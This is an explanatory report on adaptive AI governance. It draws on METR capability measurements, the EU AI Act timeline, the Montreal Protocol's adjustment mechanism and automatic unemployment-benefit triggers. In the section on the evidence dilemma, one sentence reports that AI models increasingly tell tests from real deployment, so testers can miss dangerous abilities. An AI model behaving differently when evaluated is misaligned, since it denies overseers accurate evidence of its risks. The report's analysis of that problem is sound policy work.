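# Adaptive governance of AI: policies that can adjust to rapid change, and policies prepared in advance

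## Why rules for AI go out of date, and what can be done about it

Adaptive governance means making rules that can change as the thing they govern changes. The term comes from environmental management, and writers on AI policy adopted it because the most capable AI models improve within months, while a statute usually takes years to pass and years more to amend. Governments have two main ways of coping. They can write rules that include a way to change them. Or they, and people outside government, can work out policies before there is political support for them, so that a usable text is ready when the support comes.

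The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out. The draft sorted AI systems into tiers of risk by what people used them for, so software for screening job applicants faced stricter duties than a spam filter. General-purpose models did not fit any tier because they have no single use. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, describe how negotiators had to add provisions for such models midway through the legislative process. They think that if these models had become popular only after the Act was passed, it might have been largely ineffective against them. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the last main provisions are due to apply on 2 August 2028, more than seven years after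 the proposal.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes a measure that can be set alongside those dates. Its "50% time horizon" is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The estimates below, except for the first row, are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

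| Date | Stage of the AI Act | A leading model of the time | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3 | seconds, on an older set of tasks |
| March 2023 | Negotiations continue | GPT-4 | about 3.5 minutes |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | GPT-4o | about 6 minutes |
| February 2025 | First prohibitions apply | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 1 hour |
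| August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models apply | GPT-5 | about 3.5 hours |

The jump from six minutes to three and a half hours in the Act's first year somewhat overstates the models' progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. But GPT-5 was already well past 30 minutes, and its successors went further. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In September 2026, the announcement of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on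 the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. By then, the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit assessment had still not begun to apply.

Progress is also uneven, which makes it harder to draft a single rule. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but judgment lagged behind coding. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. A statute's rule about AI-written code may be out of date in a year, while its rule about AI judgment still fits.

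### Why lawmakers fall behind

The gap between how fast a technology changes and how fast law can follow is usually called the pacing problem. Part of this gap is deliberate. Reuel and Undheim observe that legislators commonly leave a law unchanged for five or ten years. This is reasonable, since people can only plan around a law that stays the same. The practice works tolerably well in mature industries but badly in AI, where the price of getting equally good answers from a model dropped by a factor of more than 280 in two years, as Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) report in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. Each fall in cost lets more organisations use capable models and leaves governments less time to decide how to buy and oversee them.

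Laws on frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time, mostly rely on training-compute thresholds, which also go out of date. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For today's language models, it is approximately six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Regulators like this measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts. LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues, in *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, put the doubling time of training compute at roughly six months since 2010. At that rate, training compute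 grew about ninetyfold in the 39 months between the AI Act's proposal and its entry into force. Better methods also get more ability out of each operation, so a fixed threshold goes out of date even if nobody trains a bigger model.

Faster legislatures would not fully solve this, because of a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society could still steer it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, businesses, habits and infrastructure have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of the motor car. A British royal commission in the 1900s thought the most serious trouble with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct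 later. LaForge and colleagues worry mainly about the later stage, when the full risks of AI become a political priority only after society depends on it too heavily to change course.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from over 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" close to Collingridge's. AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed in the meantime. The report also gives reasons why evidence on AI is especially slow to appear. Developers have incentives to withhold important information, and tests before release don't reliably predict what a model will do in use. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real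 deployment, so testers can miss a dangerous ability before release.

AI companies have already had to act on weak evidence. In 2025, several of them could not rule out that their new models might help novices develop biological weapons, and they released the models with extra safeguards without waiting for proof either way. A company can add such safeguards in weeks and remove them just as quickly. A legislature that wants to act on weak evidence needs a similarly quick way to revise its rules.

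### Writing change into the rule

Governments mostly revise policies ad hoc, amending them when pressure builds, with no procedure set in advance. Lawmakers added general-purpose models to the AI Act mid-course in this way. Planned adaptation is revision that the original policy provides for, with a stated time or signal, a named decision-maker and a procedure. Lawmakers have four common devices for it.

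A review clause requires somebody to re-examine a policy by a set date or at set intervals. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits on common air pollutants every five years, though the agency has often missed the deadline and campaigners have sued to force the review. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, enacted in 1994 for ten years, ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. A trigger is a condition that starts a review or changes what a rule requires. For example, American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, which happened four times in March 2020. Delegated power is authority that a legislature gives to an agency or the executive to change specified parts of a law.

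None of these devices does much until its drafters have settled five questions:

1. What indicator will somebody watch to tell whether the rule needs changing?
2. Who decides?
3. How far may the decision-maker change the rule?
4. How long does a change take, from the signal to the new rule taking effect?
5. What stops people from abusing the power?

American drug law faced its own pacing problem in the 1980s, when chemists were selling slightly altered versions of banned drugs faster than the government could ban them. In 1984 Congress let the Attorney General temporarily put a new substance under the strictest controls to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety", judged from how people are abusing the substance and the risk to public health. The Attorney General can use only that one schedule of controls, and must give at least 30 days' public notice. The main safeguard is that the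 order expires after two years, with one further year possible, unless the government completes the ordinary, slower procedure. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in *Touby v. United States* (1991). Its weakness is that the hazard test leaves a lot to one official's judgment.

The best-known plan with harder indicators concerns floods. London's Thames Barrier has been in service since 1982, and the sea will eventually rise too high for it, but nobody knows when. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, therefore published a plan in 2012, Thames Estuary 2100, that doesn't depend on a single forecast. The agency watches ten indicators, including sea level, peak surge tides, the condition of the flood walls and the amount of building on the flood plain. The plan has alternative branches for later in the century, such as improving the existing Barrier or building a new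 one further downstream, each designed for a different amount of sea-level rise. Planners call this approach adaptive pathways. To work out when they must choose a branch, they estimate when the water will reach the level at which the present defences would be inadequate, then subtract the years needed to design and build the replacement. If the sea rises faster, they must choose sooner. After its first full review, the agency brought forward the date for raising the defences upstream of the Barrier from 2065 to 2050.

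When an indicator rises at a steady rate, planners can wait until it is fairly close to the level they are preparing for. At 5 millimetres a year, a thirty-year building time means acting 15 centimetres below that level. When the indicator doubles at regular intervals, the decision may have to come at a small fraction of the level. If the indicator doubles every *d* days and changing the rule takes *L* days, a rule that must be in force at level *H* needs a decision when the indicator stands at *H* ÷ 2^(*L*/*d*). METR estimated that time horizons since 2023 had doubled every 131 days. At that rate, a government that wants a rule in place by the time models reach a 16-hour horizon, and needs two years to make it, has to start when the best models manage 20 minutes. If an agency can make the rule in 90 days, it can wait until they manage about 10 hours, and by then it will know far more about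 what it is regulating.

The calculation is also very sensitive to the growth rate. METR got a doubling time of 89 days when it used only models since 2024. At that rate, work on a rule that takes two years would have to begin when models can do tasks of about 3 minutes. No legislature would act on such a weak signal, and it would probably be a mistake to do so.

Better forecasting is of limited help. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a time horizon of about 24 hours, with a range from 15 to 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by 5 March METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and the forecast already looked much too conservative to her. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than the range of her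 forecast. A policy trigger tied to such a number could go off a year early or a year late on the same underlying facts. The faster an indicator moves, the earlier somebody must act on it, and the less anyone can trust the reading.

### Having a policy ready

An adjustable rule must first pass a legislature, and most proposals never do. The standard account of when they succeed is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon, a political scientist, drew on 247 interviews over four years with people in and around the US government who worked on health and transport. He concluded that problems, policies and politics usually develop in separate "streams", rather than in order from a problem to a solution. Officials come to regard some condition as a problem. Specialists in agencies, universities and congressional offices develop policies, often for years and without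 being asked. Politics changes with elections, public mood and organised pressure. When a problem becomes pressing or the politics shifts, a "policy window" opens, and for a short time a proposal that was politically blocked can pass. It passes if someone brings the problem, policy and politics together before the window closes.

One of Kingdon's examples is urban mass transit. Its advocates offered much the same proposal first as a cure for traffic congestion, then for air pollution, then for the energy shortage, depending on which problem had Washington's attention. Other policy windows open on a schedule, such as when budgets are set or laws are due for renewal. A sunset clause creates a policy window on a known date, which is one reason a government might want both an adjustable rule and a stock of prepared amendments.

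The theory is better at explaining past successes than at predicting new ones. Analysts tend to notice that a window was open only after someone has used it. But the practical advice still holds, because it doesn't depend on knowing when a window will open.

*After Disaster* (1997), by Thomas Birkland, studies the most dramatic way for a window to open, which he calls a focusing event. Such an event is sudden and rare, does visible harm or points to greater harm to come, and reaches the public and policymakers at almost the same moment. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 is a clear example. Bills on liability for oil spills had circulated in Congress since the 1970s without passing, and the Oil Pollution Act became law seventeen months after the spill. Birkland found that a disaster alone is often not enough to change policy. In the United States, an organised community of engineers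 and scientists brought proposals to each hearing on earthquakes. No group that well organised worked on hurricanes, and comparable destruction led to less change in hurricane policy.

The economist Milton Friedman had made the same point as advice to his own side. In the 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*, he wrote that only a crisis, real or perceived, produces real change, and that what people then do depends on "the ideas that are lying around". He thought people like himself should keep alternatives available until policymakers needed them. For AI policy, such an idea is most useful as an off-the-shelf proposal, detailed enough to be adopted quickly and ideally including legal text, a budget and a named agency.

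Friedman's remark applies equally to bad ideas. A legislature in a hurry will use whatever text already exists, even if it doesn't fit the accident that has just happened. LaForge and colleagues warn that policymakers may panic over a new AI function and regulate it in a way that locks in some of its more dangerous aspects. A prepared policy lowers that risk only if its drafters considered more than one kind of accident, or if the text is easy to correct.

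### The objection to flexible rules

Adjustable rules make it harder for firms to plan. A company that spends heavily to meet a standard this year may find that an agency has changed it by the next. Lobbyists also get more opportunities, because they can try to influence an adjustable rule at every review instead of only when a law is passed. Companies will have staff for each review, and the public mostly won't. The imbalance is greater with AI, since much of the expertise is inside the regulated firms. Democratic control is also weaker, because voters can remove a legislator who passed a bad law but have very little power over an official who adjusts a technical annex. Reuel and Undheim favour adaptive governance, but they list regulatory uncertainty, regulatory capture and insufficient oversight among its risks.

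The usual reply is that supposedly fixed rules change too, only later and with less warning. The AI Act's main high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and the amendment postponing them until December 2027 took effect on 27 July, six days before that deadline (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A firm that knows which indicator can trigger a change, how far the rule can move and how much notice it will get is arguably better placed than one that has to guess what a parliament will do under pressure. Winickoff and King, in *Why innovation needs smarter governance, not just faster tech*, go further and include reducing regulatory uncertainty among the aims of adaptable governance. Their examples are Dutch road trials of self-driving vehicles and a moderated social network for children run by LEGO. Neither example is much evidence of whether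 firms can plan around a binding rule that keeps changing.

Defenders of flexible rules answer concerns about lobbying and democratic control by saying that the legislature can set limits beforehand. It can cap how far an agency may go, make it publish its reasons, or keep a veto. Each of these safeguards has drawbacks. A veto period adds to the delay, and a tight cap may leave the agency unable to keep up with the technology, which was the reason for giving it the power. An agency that can tighten a rule can usually loosen it too, and in any given year the side with more at stake may well want it looser. Defenders are relying on good drafting to keep revisions tied to the evidence despite these problems. Whether it can depends on how agencies, companies and legislatures behave over decades, which can be checked against the record of existing adjustable rules, such as those governments have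 used to protect the ozone layer since 1987.

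## The Montreal Protocol: a treaty that can be tightened without renegotiation

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers once put in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. To limit CFCs, governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it took effect on 1 January 1989. The *Final Report* (1989) of a UN Environment Programme (UNEP) working group describes the treaty's scientific basis as a theoretical prediction that large ozone losses would eventually follow if use of the gases kept growing. The negotiators agreed on fairly modest cuts and included two ways to change them in the treaty.

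### Adjustments and amendments

An adjustment changes the limits or dates for a substance that the treaty already controls. Paragraph 9 of *Article 2*, in the current text published by the UN's Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, sets out the rules. An adjustment must start from an expert assessment. The Secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must try to reach consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds majority of those voting is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision binds every party, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after governments receive formal notice. No parliament has to ratify it. The parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus, though knowing they could lose a vote changes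 how governments negotiate.

The original 1987 voting rule required a two-thirds majority that represented at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances, which gave the big industrial economies a veto. In 1989, several developing countries asked for a rule that no decision affecting them could pass without the consent of all of them. In 1990, they got the double majority instead.

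Adding a new substance requires an amendment. Under *Article 9* of the parent treaty, the 1985 Vienna Convention (Ozone Secretariat), a two-thirds vote adopts an amendment, but countries must then ratify it. It takes effect 90 days after two-thirds of the parties ratify it, unless the amendment sets another threshold, and it binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties lowered the threshold to 20 ratifications for the amendments below, but adjustments were still much quicker.

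| Change | Adopted | In force | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| London adjustments | 29 June 1990 | 7 March 1991 | 8 months |
| London Amendment | 29 June 1990 | 10 August 1992 | 25 months |
| Copenhagen adjustments | 25 November 1992 | 22 September 1993 | 10 months |
| Copenhagen Amendment | 25 November 1992 | 14 June 1994 | 19 months |
| Kigali Amendment | 15 October 2016 | 1 January 2019 | 26 months |

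As early as the 1990 London meeting, the parties asked for a review of Article 9 to speed up amendments, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/16*, but the two-thirds default still applies.

### How the CFC phase-out moved from never to 1996

Article 6 of the treaty requires the parties to assess their controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using current scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each assessment, the parties appoint expert panels, which have a year to report. The panels supply the evidence but cannot change the limits.

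Officials set up the first four panels in October 1988, before the treaty was in force. The science panel drew on 136 scientists from 25 countries. The technology panel had 110 experts, with separate groups for refrigeration, foams, solvents, aerosols and fire extinguishers, so it could tell governments which uses of CFCs industry could give up soon. Some delegations complained that few experts came from developing countries; the economics panel had only two. The technology and economics panels later merged, which left three panels.

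By August 1989, UNEP's working group had evidence that chlorine and bromine from man-made chemicals were the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. Winter ozone over the northern mid-latitudes had fallen by 3 to 5.5% since 1969, more than natural causes could explain. The models that guided the 1987 talks had left out the chemical reactions behind the polar losses. The hole had appeared when the atmosphere held about 1.5 to 2 parts per billion of chlorine. By 1989 it held 3, and that figure would at least double over the next century even if every country obeyed the 1987 treaty. Because CFCs last for decades, even half the current use would add chlorine faster than the atmosphere could remove it, so closing the hole required ending production.

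The parties tightened the treaty in London in June 1990, setting a phase-out date of 2000. According to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), many developed countries had wanted 1997. They instead got a clause, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex I* (1990), committing all parties to review the schedule in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating" it. The panels prepared supplementary reports for the 1992 review, two years earlier than the treaty required.

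UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* (1992) records that Robert Watson, who chaired the panels, told delegates in Copenhagen in November 1992 that ozone depletion was significantly worse than in 1990. He also said that the phase-out was running about three years ahead of the London schedule and costing much less than estimated in 1989, and that industry could give up CFCs between 1995 and 1997. The parties chose 1996, a year earlier than the date those developed countries had sought unsuccessfully in London.

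The table shows the annual limit on CFC consumption for developed countries under each version of the treaty, as a percentage of each country's 1986 consumption. Consumption is the sum of each CFC's tonnage multiplied by its ozone-depleting potential, a measure of the damage it does per tonne.

| Period | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 1993 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
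| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| July 1998 to 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 onwards | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The original treaty would have let a developed country consume a total of 4.75 times its 1986 annual amount of CFCs between July 1993 and the end of 1999. The parties cut that total to 2.95 times in London and then to 1.0 in Copenhagen, excluding exemptions for essential uses. The London schedule was looser at the start because the parties dropped the 20% cut due in 1993 in exchange for steeper cuts later. Developing countries had until 2010 to finish their phase-out, and a Multilateral Fund, paid for by richer countries, helped with the cost.

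The London adjustments took effect about 29 months after the panels were created. Companies got less warning in the second round. The Copenhagen adjustments became binding on 22 September 1993, just over three months before the 75% cut applied on 1 January 1994. Firms had known about the decision for thirteen months by the time the cut applied, and many had already acted.

The parties have since adjusted the treaty in 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018. The 2007 adjustment brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs, the less damaging gases that had replaced many CFCs. The 2018 adjustment slightly loosened the rules by widening the permitted uses of a small remaining quantity of HCFCs, but nearly all the large changes have made the limits stricter. The Ozone Secretariat reported in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

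### The Kigali Amendment

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs and HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs. These don't deplete the ozone layer, but the common ones warm the climate over a thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The treaty didn't cover them, so controlling them required an amendment.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, was among the first to suggest an HFC amendment, in 2008, as its staff recall in *10 Years After Kigali* (Kaur, Doniger and colleagues, 2026). In 2009 the island states of Micronesia and Mauritius formally proposed one, and the United States, Canada and Mexico followed with their own proposal. The North American draft already aimed at an 85% cut, in the early 2030s for developed countries and about a decade later for the rest. India, China and others objected that HFCs belonged under the UN climate treaties,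 which required less of developing countries, and that substitutes were expensive. The sponsors kept resubmitting their drafts.

The politics then shifted over about three years. In June 2013 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to work together on phasing down HFCs through the Montreal Protocol. India, long the most prominent opponent, submitted its own draft amendment in April 2015. That November the parties agreed in Dubai to work towards an amendment in 2016, and the Paris climate agreement followed a month later. Chemical companies had begun selling refrigerants that caused much less warming, and limits on HFCs would enlarge the market for them.

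UNEP's *Updated consolidation of the amendment proposals submitted by parties* (2016), prepared by the treaty's secretariat three weeks before the deal, sets out four rival drafts from 41 parties. Comparing the drafts with the current treaty gives a fair idea of what drafting in advance achieved. Much of the structure survived, including a new annex listing HFCs and a new article with falling limits. The treaty also includes, word for word, the EU's sentence allowing its members to meet their HFC limits jointly. The United States, Canada, Mexico and India had wanted to require consensus for any change to the warming values assigned to each gas, but the ordinary voting rule applies. The treaty also leaves out India's definition of conversion costs, which counted factory owners' lost profits.

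The hard part was agreeing on the numbers. In July 2016 the parties were still listing their preferred baselines, freeze dates and first cuts, and they settled them in an all-night session that ended on the morning of 15 October. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) gives the resulting schedule. Developed countries started in 2019 and must cut HFCs by 85% by 2036. Most developing countries started in 2024 and must cut them by 80% by 2045. A smaller group that includes India starts in 2028 and must cut them by 85% by 2047. These final cuts are close to those in the 2009 draft, but the end dates are a few years later. By October 2026, 175 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment, and world production and consumption of HFCs had peaked in 2023. Because HFCs are now controlled substances, the parties can tighten the phase-down dates by adjustment.

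*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, proposes drafting AI treaties before a crisis and uses Kigali as its example. It describes a complete American-led draft that was ready years before the politics allowed it, and so made a faster agreement possible. That is about half right. Governments argued over the draft in public for seven years, and its opponents ended up writing versions of their own. This achieved a lot, because by 2016 the dispute had narrowed mostly to dates and money. Diplomacy between a few large countries then made agreement possible, and no disaster was needed. The wait was harmful, though, because HFC use was growing by 10 to 15% a year in 2016, and at that rate it would roughly double, or more, in seven years.

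### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI diplomacy may lack some of the advantages that ozone diplomacy had, but it shares the advantage of having few producers. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and by June 1990 the treaty's 60 parties accounted for over 90% of production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. A handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, build the most capable AI models. But this also means that either the United States or China can block an agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues judged in March 2026 that the United States had no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty, and that China could not accept inspections giving outsiders access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Concentration also matters less once a developer publishes a model's weights, since anyone can then copy them at almost no cost, whereas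 each tonne of CFCs had to be manufactured.

A bigger difference is that CFCs had substitutes. DuPont could stop making CFCs and sell their replacements, often to the same customers. The replacements were expensive at first, and in 1989 some delegations argued that nobody would make them commercially unless governments discouraged or banned CFCs. Costs then fell faster than the economists had expected, partly because the treaty had created a market for the replacements. AI companies can reduce particular dangers, for instance by training a model to refuse requests about biological weapons. But there is no obvious substitute for general capability, which customers pay for and which worries governments most.

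Measurement was the ozone regime's great strength. Weather services had tracked ozone since the 1950s, and anybody could compare a chlorine level of 3 parts per billion with the level at which the ozone hole appeared. Atmospheric readings also let governments check on one another. At their November 2026 meeting, the parties discussed a gap between reported emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, and the higher emissions implied by air measurements. Detection doesn't guarantee enforcement, however. The parties encouraged countries to share data voluntarily and asked the science panel for further analysis. AI has no comparable quantity to measure. METR's time horizons measure ability rather than harm, with very wide margins of error, and Wilkinson and colleagues list disagreement over basic facts among the barriers to cooperation. The *International AI Safety Report* brings together experts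 from many countries, as the ozone panels do, but no treaty obliges governments to meet and reconsider their rules when it comes out.

It is less clear whether the protocol's trade restrictions would work for AI. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in controlled substances with countries outside it, so a country that stayed out risked losing supplies and customers. In 1989 UNEP's director proposed bringing forward the ban on exports to such countries by two years, to give them a further reason to join. Advanced AI chips could give governments similar leverage, because few companies can make them. The United States already restricts exports of these chips, but to slow China's progress, and China can't get them by signing a treaty.

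Even with these advantages, the ozone timetable would be too slow for AI. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 131 days, the rate METR estimated, they would grow about a hundredfold in the 29 months that the London adjustments took. The six months' notice and the standard six-month wait alone would allow roughly a sevenfold increase, not counting the time needed to assess the evidence and debate it.

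## Unemployment benefits that lengthen automatically, and proposals to copy them for AI job losses

A benefit formula can change policy much faster than the ozone treaty can. Under a 1970 law, the American Extended Benefits programme lengthens unemployment benefits in any state where unemployment passes a set level, without a vote or an official's judgment. The US Department of Labor does the calculation every week, and a change takes effect about three weeks after the end of the period measured.

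### How the triggers work

Most states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. The Extended Benefits program normally adds 13 more, and the state and federal governments each pay half. The main indicator for triggering the extension is the insured unemployment rate, averaged over 13 weeks. This is the share of workers covered by unemployment insurance who are claiming regular benefits. It is usually lower than the familiar unemployment rate because many jobless people don't qualify or don't claim.

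*Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely* (Bell, Hedin and colleagues, 2021) explains the two tests that apply in every state. The insured unemployment rate must be at least 5%, and it must be at least 120% of its average in the same 13 weeks of the two previous years. The second test is known as the look-back test. Comparing the same weeks was apparently a simple way to allow for seasonal changes in claims when adjusting each state's weekly figures was difficult. The extra benefits stop when the rate fails either test.

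Suppose a state's insured rate is 2.5% before a recession, jumps to 5.5% and stays there for three years. The worksheet in the Department of Labor's *UI Report Handbook No. 401* (2019) divides the current rate by the average of the two earlier ones, which gives these results:

| Year after the jump | Insured rate | Average of the two previous years | Ratio | Extra weeks paid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
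| First | 5.5% | 2.5% | 220% | Yes |
| Second | 5.5% | 4.0% | 138% | Yes |
| Third | 5.5% | 5.5% | 100% | No |

In the third year, the state has as many claimants as in the first, but the extra weeks stop. They would restart only if the insured unemployment rate reached 6.6%. A slow rise in the rate can also fail to trigger the extra weeks at all. If the rate goes from 5.0% to 5.4% to 5.8% in successive years, the last figure is only 112% of the average of the other two, below the required 120%.

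States can adopt two other triggers. One is an insured rate of 6% with no look-back. The other uses the total unemployment rate, which comes from a monthly household survey and includes people who aren't claiming benefits. Under this trigger, claimants get 13 extra weeks when the three-month average reaches 6.5% and 20 when it reaches 8%, but the average must also be at least 110% of its level in either of the two previous years. Only ten states had this trigger before the pandemic, and about half had it by March 2021. When the federal government offered to pay the whole cost, several legislatures adopted the trigger and repealed it afterwards.

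### What happened after 2008 and in 2020

California's extended benefits began in March 2009, when its total unemployment rate was 9.7%. They ended in May 2012, when the rate was 10.9%, and nearly 100,000 people lost their payments. Congress had temporarily let states compare their current unemployment rate with rates from the previous three years instead of two, but unemployment in California had been high for so long that the state failed even this easier test.

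Since the early 1980s, the insured rate has also left out people who are receiving extended benefits. When long-term unemployment grows, more claimants use up their regular benefits and move to an extension, so the rate falls while just as many people are out of work. California's official insured rate in May 2012 was 3.89%. Bell and colleagues recalculated it with the missing claimants and got 7.56%, enough to have kept the benefits going until about September under the 6% trigger.

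The triggers worked well at the start of the pandemic, and every state except South Dakota qualified for extended benefits in 2020. Minnesota lost its extended benefits in December, when the official rate fell to 4.8%. That rate leaves out people on extensions, and with them included it was 7.4% and rising. Bell and colleagues found that by late March 2021, 32 states and territories had lost the benefits too early for this reason, and that at least 314,000 people there had been using them. Some of these people could move to an emergency programme that Congress had set up separately.

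Since creating the permanent programme, Congress has supplemented its triggers with temporary extensions seven times, in 1971, 1974, 1982, 1991, 2002, 2008 and 2020. A Congressional Research Service history (2003) covers the earlier ones. These extensions can be far more generous than the formula, and the pandemic one eventually offered 53 weeks. But they depend on Congress acting in time, and the 2008 programme lapsed five times before it ended for good in 2013. When the pandemic extension lapsed in December 2020, Congress renewed it within days, yet about 185,000 Californians whose benefits had run out couldn't claim again until March.

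### Repairing the triggers

People have long known about the programme's faults. The Congressional Research Service (2014) discusses recommendations that a federal advisory council made in 1994. Bell and colleagues want the insured rate to include everyone on an extension. In 2019 Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, suggested a different test for when to send cash to households. Payments would start when the three-month average of the national unemployment rate was at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest level of the previous 12 months.

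A 2025 bill from Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Michael Bennet combined several of these ideas. According to the Office of Senator Michael Bennet's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025), any state would qualify for 13 extra weeks if the country met Sahm's condition, or if average unemployment in the state or the country reached 5.5%. Higher rates would add more weeks, and the federal government would pay for all the extra weeks. The bill would also drop the 120% look-back and count people on extensions. Sahm's condition would start the extra weeks early in a downturn, and the 5.5% level would keep them going if unemployment stayed high. Sahm's condition could not do that alone, because the 12-month low it uses for comparison would soon rise too.

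Sahm's condition can give false alarms. The country met it in July 2024, when unemployment was only 4.3%, and no recession followed. Under the bill, every state would have offered 13 extra weeks of benefits. This would probably have cost little, since only people who had used up their regular benefits could have collected them.

Ending extended benefits at the right time may be harder than starting them, because unemployment can fall when people give up looking for work. The Economic Policy Institute's *Proposed tiers of extended benefits and economic benchmarks* would therefore shorten benefits only after unemployment falls and the share of people of prime working age who have jobs rises. In one tier, that share has to rise by 0.2 percentage points over three months.

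### Plans for job losses caused by AI

AI companies have also published plans. *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sorted nine ideas from outside experts into three scenarios by severity, but didn't define the scenarios with figures. It assigned training grants to nearly all scenarios, taxes on AI output to moderate disruption, and national wealth funds with stakes in AI to the most dramatic changes. One idea, from Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning, was a programme for displaced workers that would start at about $700 million a year and grow or shrink with job losses.

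In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) added thresholds in its Economic Policy Framework, with the national unemployment rate as the main trigger. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes first getting existing benefit programmes to work properly at scale, then defining automatic support. In Congress, a bill by Representative Greg Casar would tax large AI companies and spend the money on public jobs in areas such as housing and child care. The tax rate would rise if unemployment did (Office of Representative Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026).

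| Proposal | Indicator | Threshold | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest tier | National unemployment | About 5% | Investment accounts for all citizens, wage insurance, training grants |
| Anthropic, middle tier | National unemployment | About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, payments to people who have used them up |
| Anthropic, top tier | National unemployment | Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, possibly new taxes and a basic income |
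| OpenAI | Measures of displacement | Left open | Cash, training, wage insurance |
| Wyden and Bennet's 2025 bill | State or national unemployment, three-month average | 5.5%, 6.5%, 7.5%, 8.5% | 13, 26, 39 or 52 extra weeks of benefits |
| Casar's 2026 bill | Unemployment | A rise in the rate | Higher tax on AI companies, more public jobs |

(Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one.)

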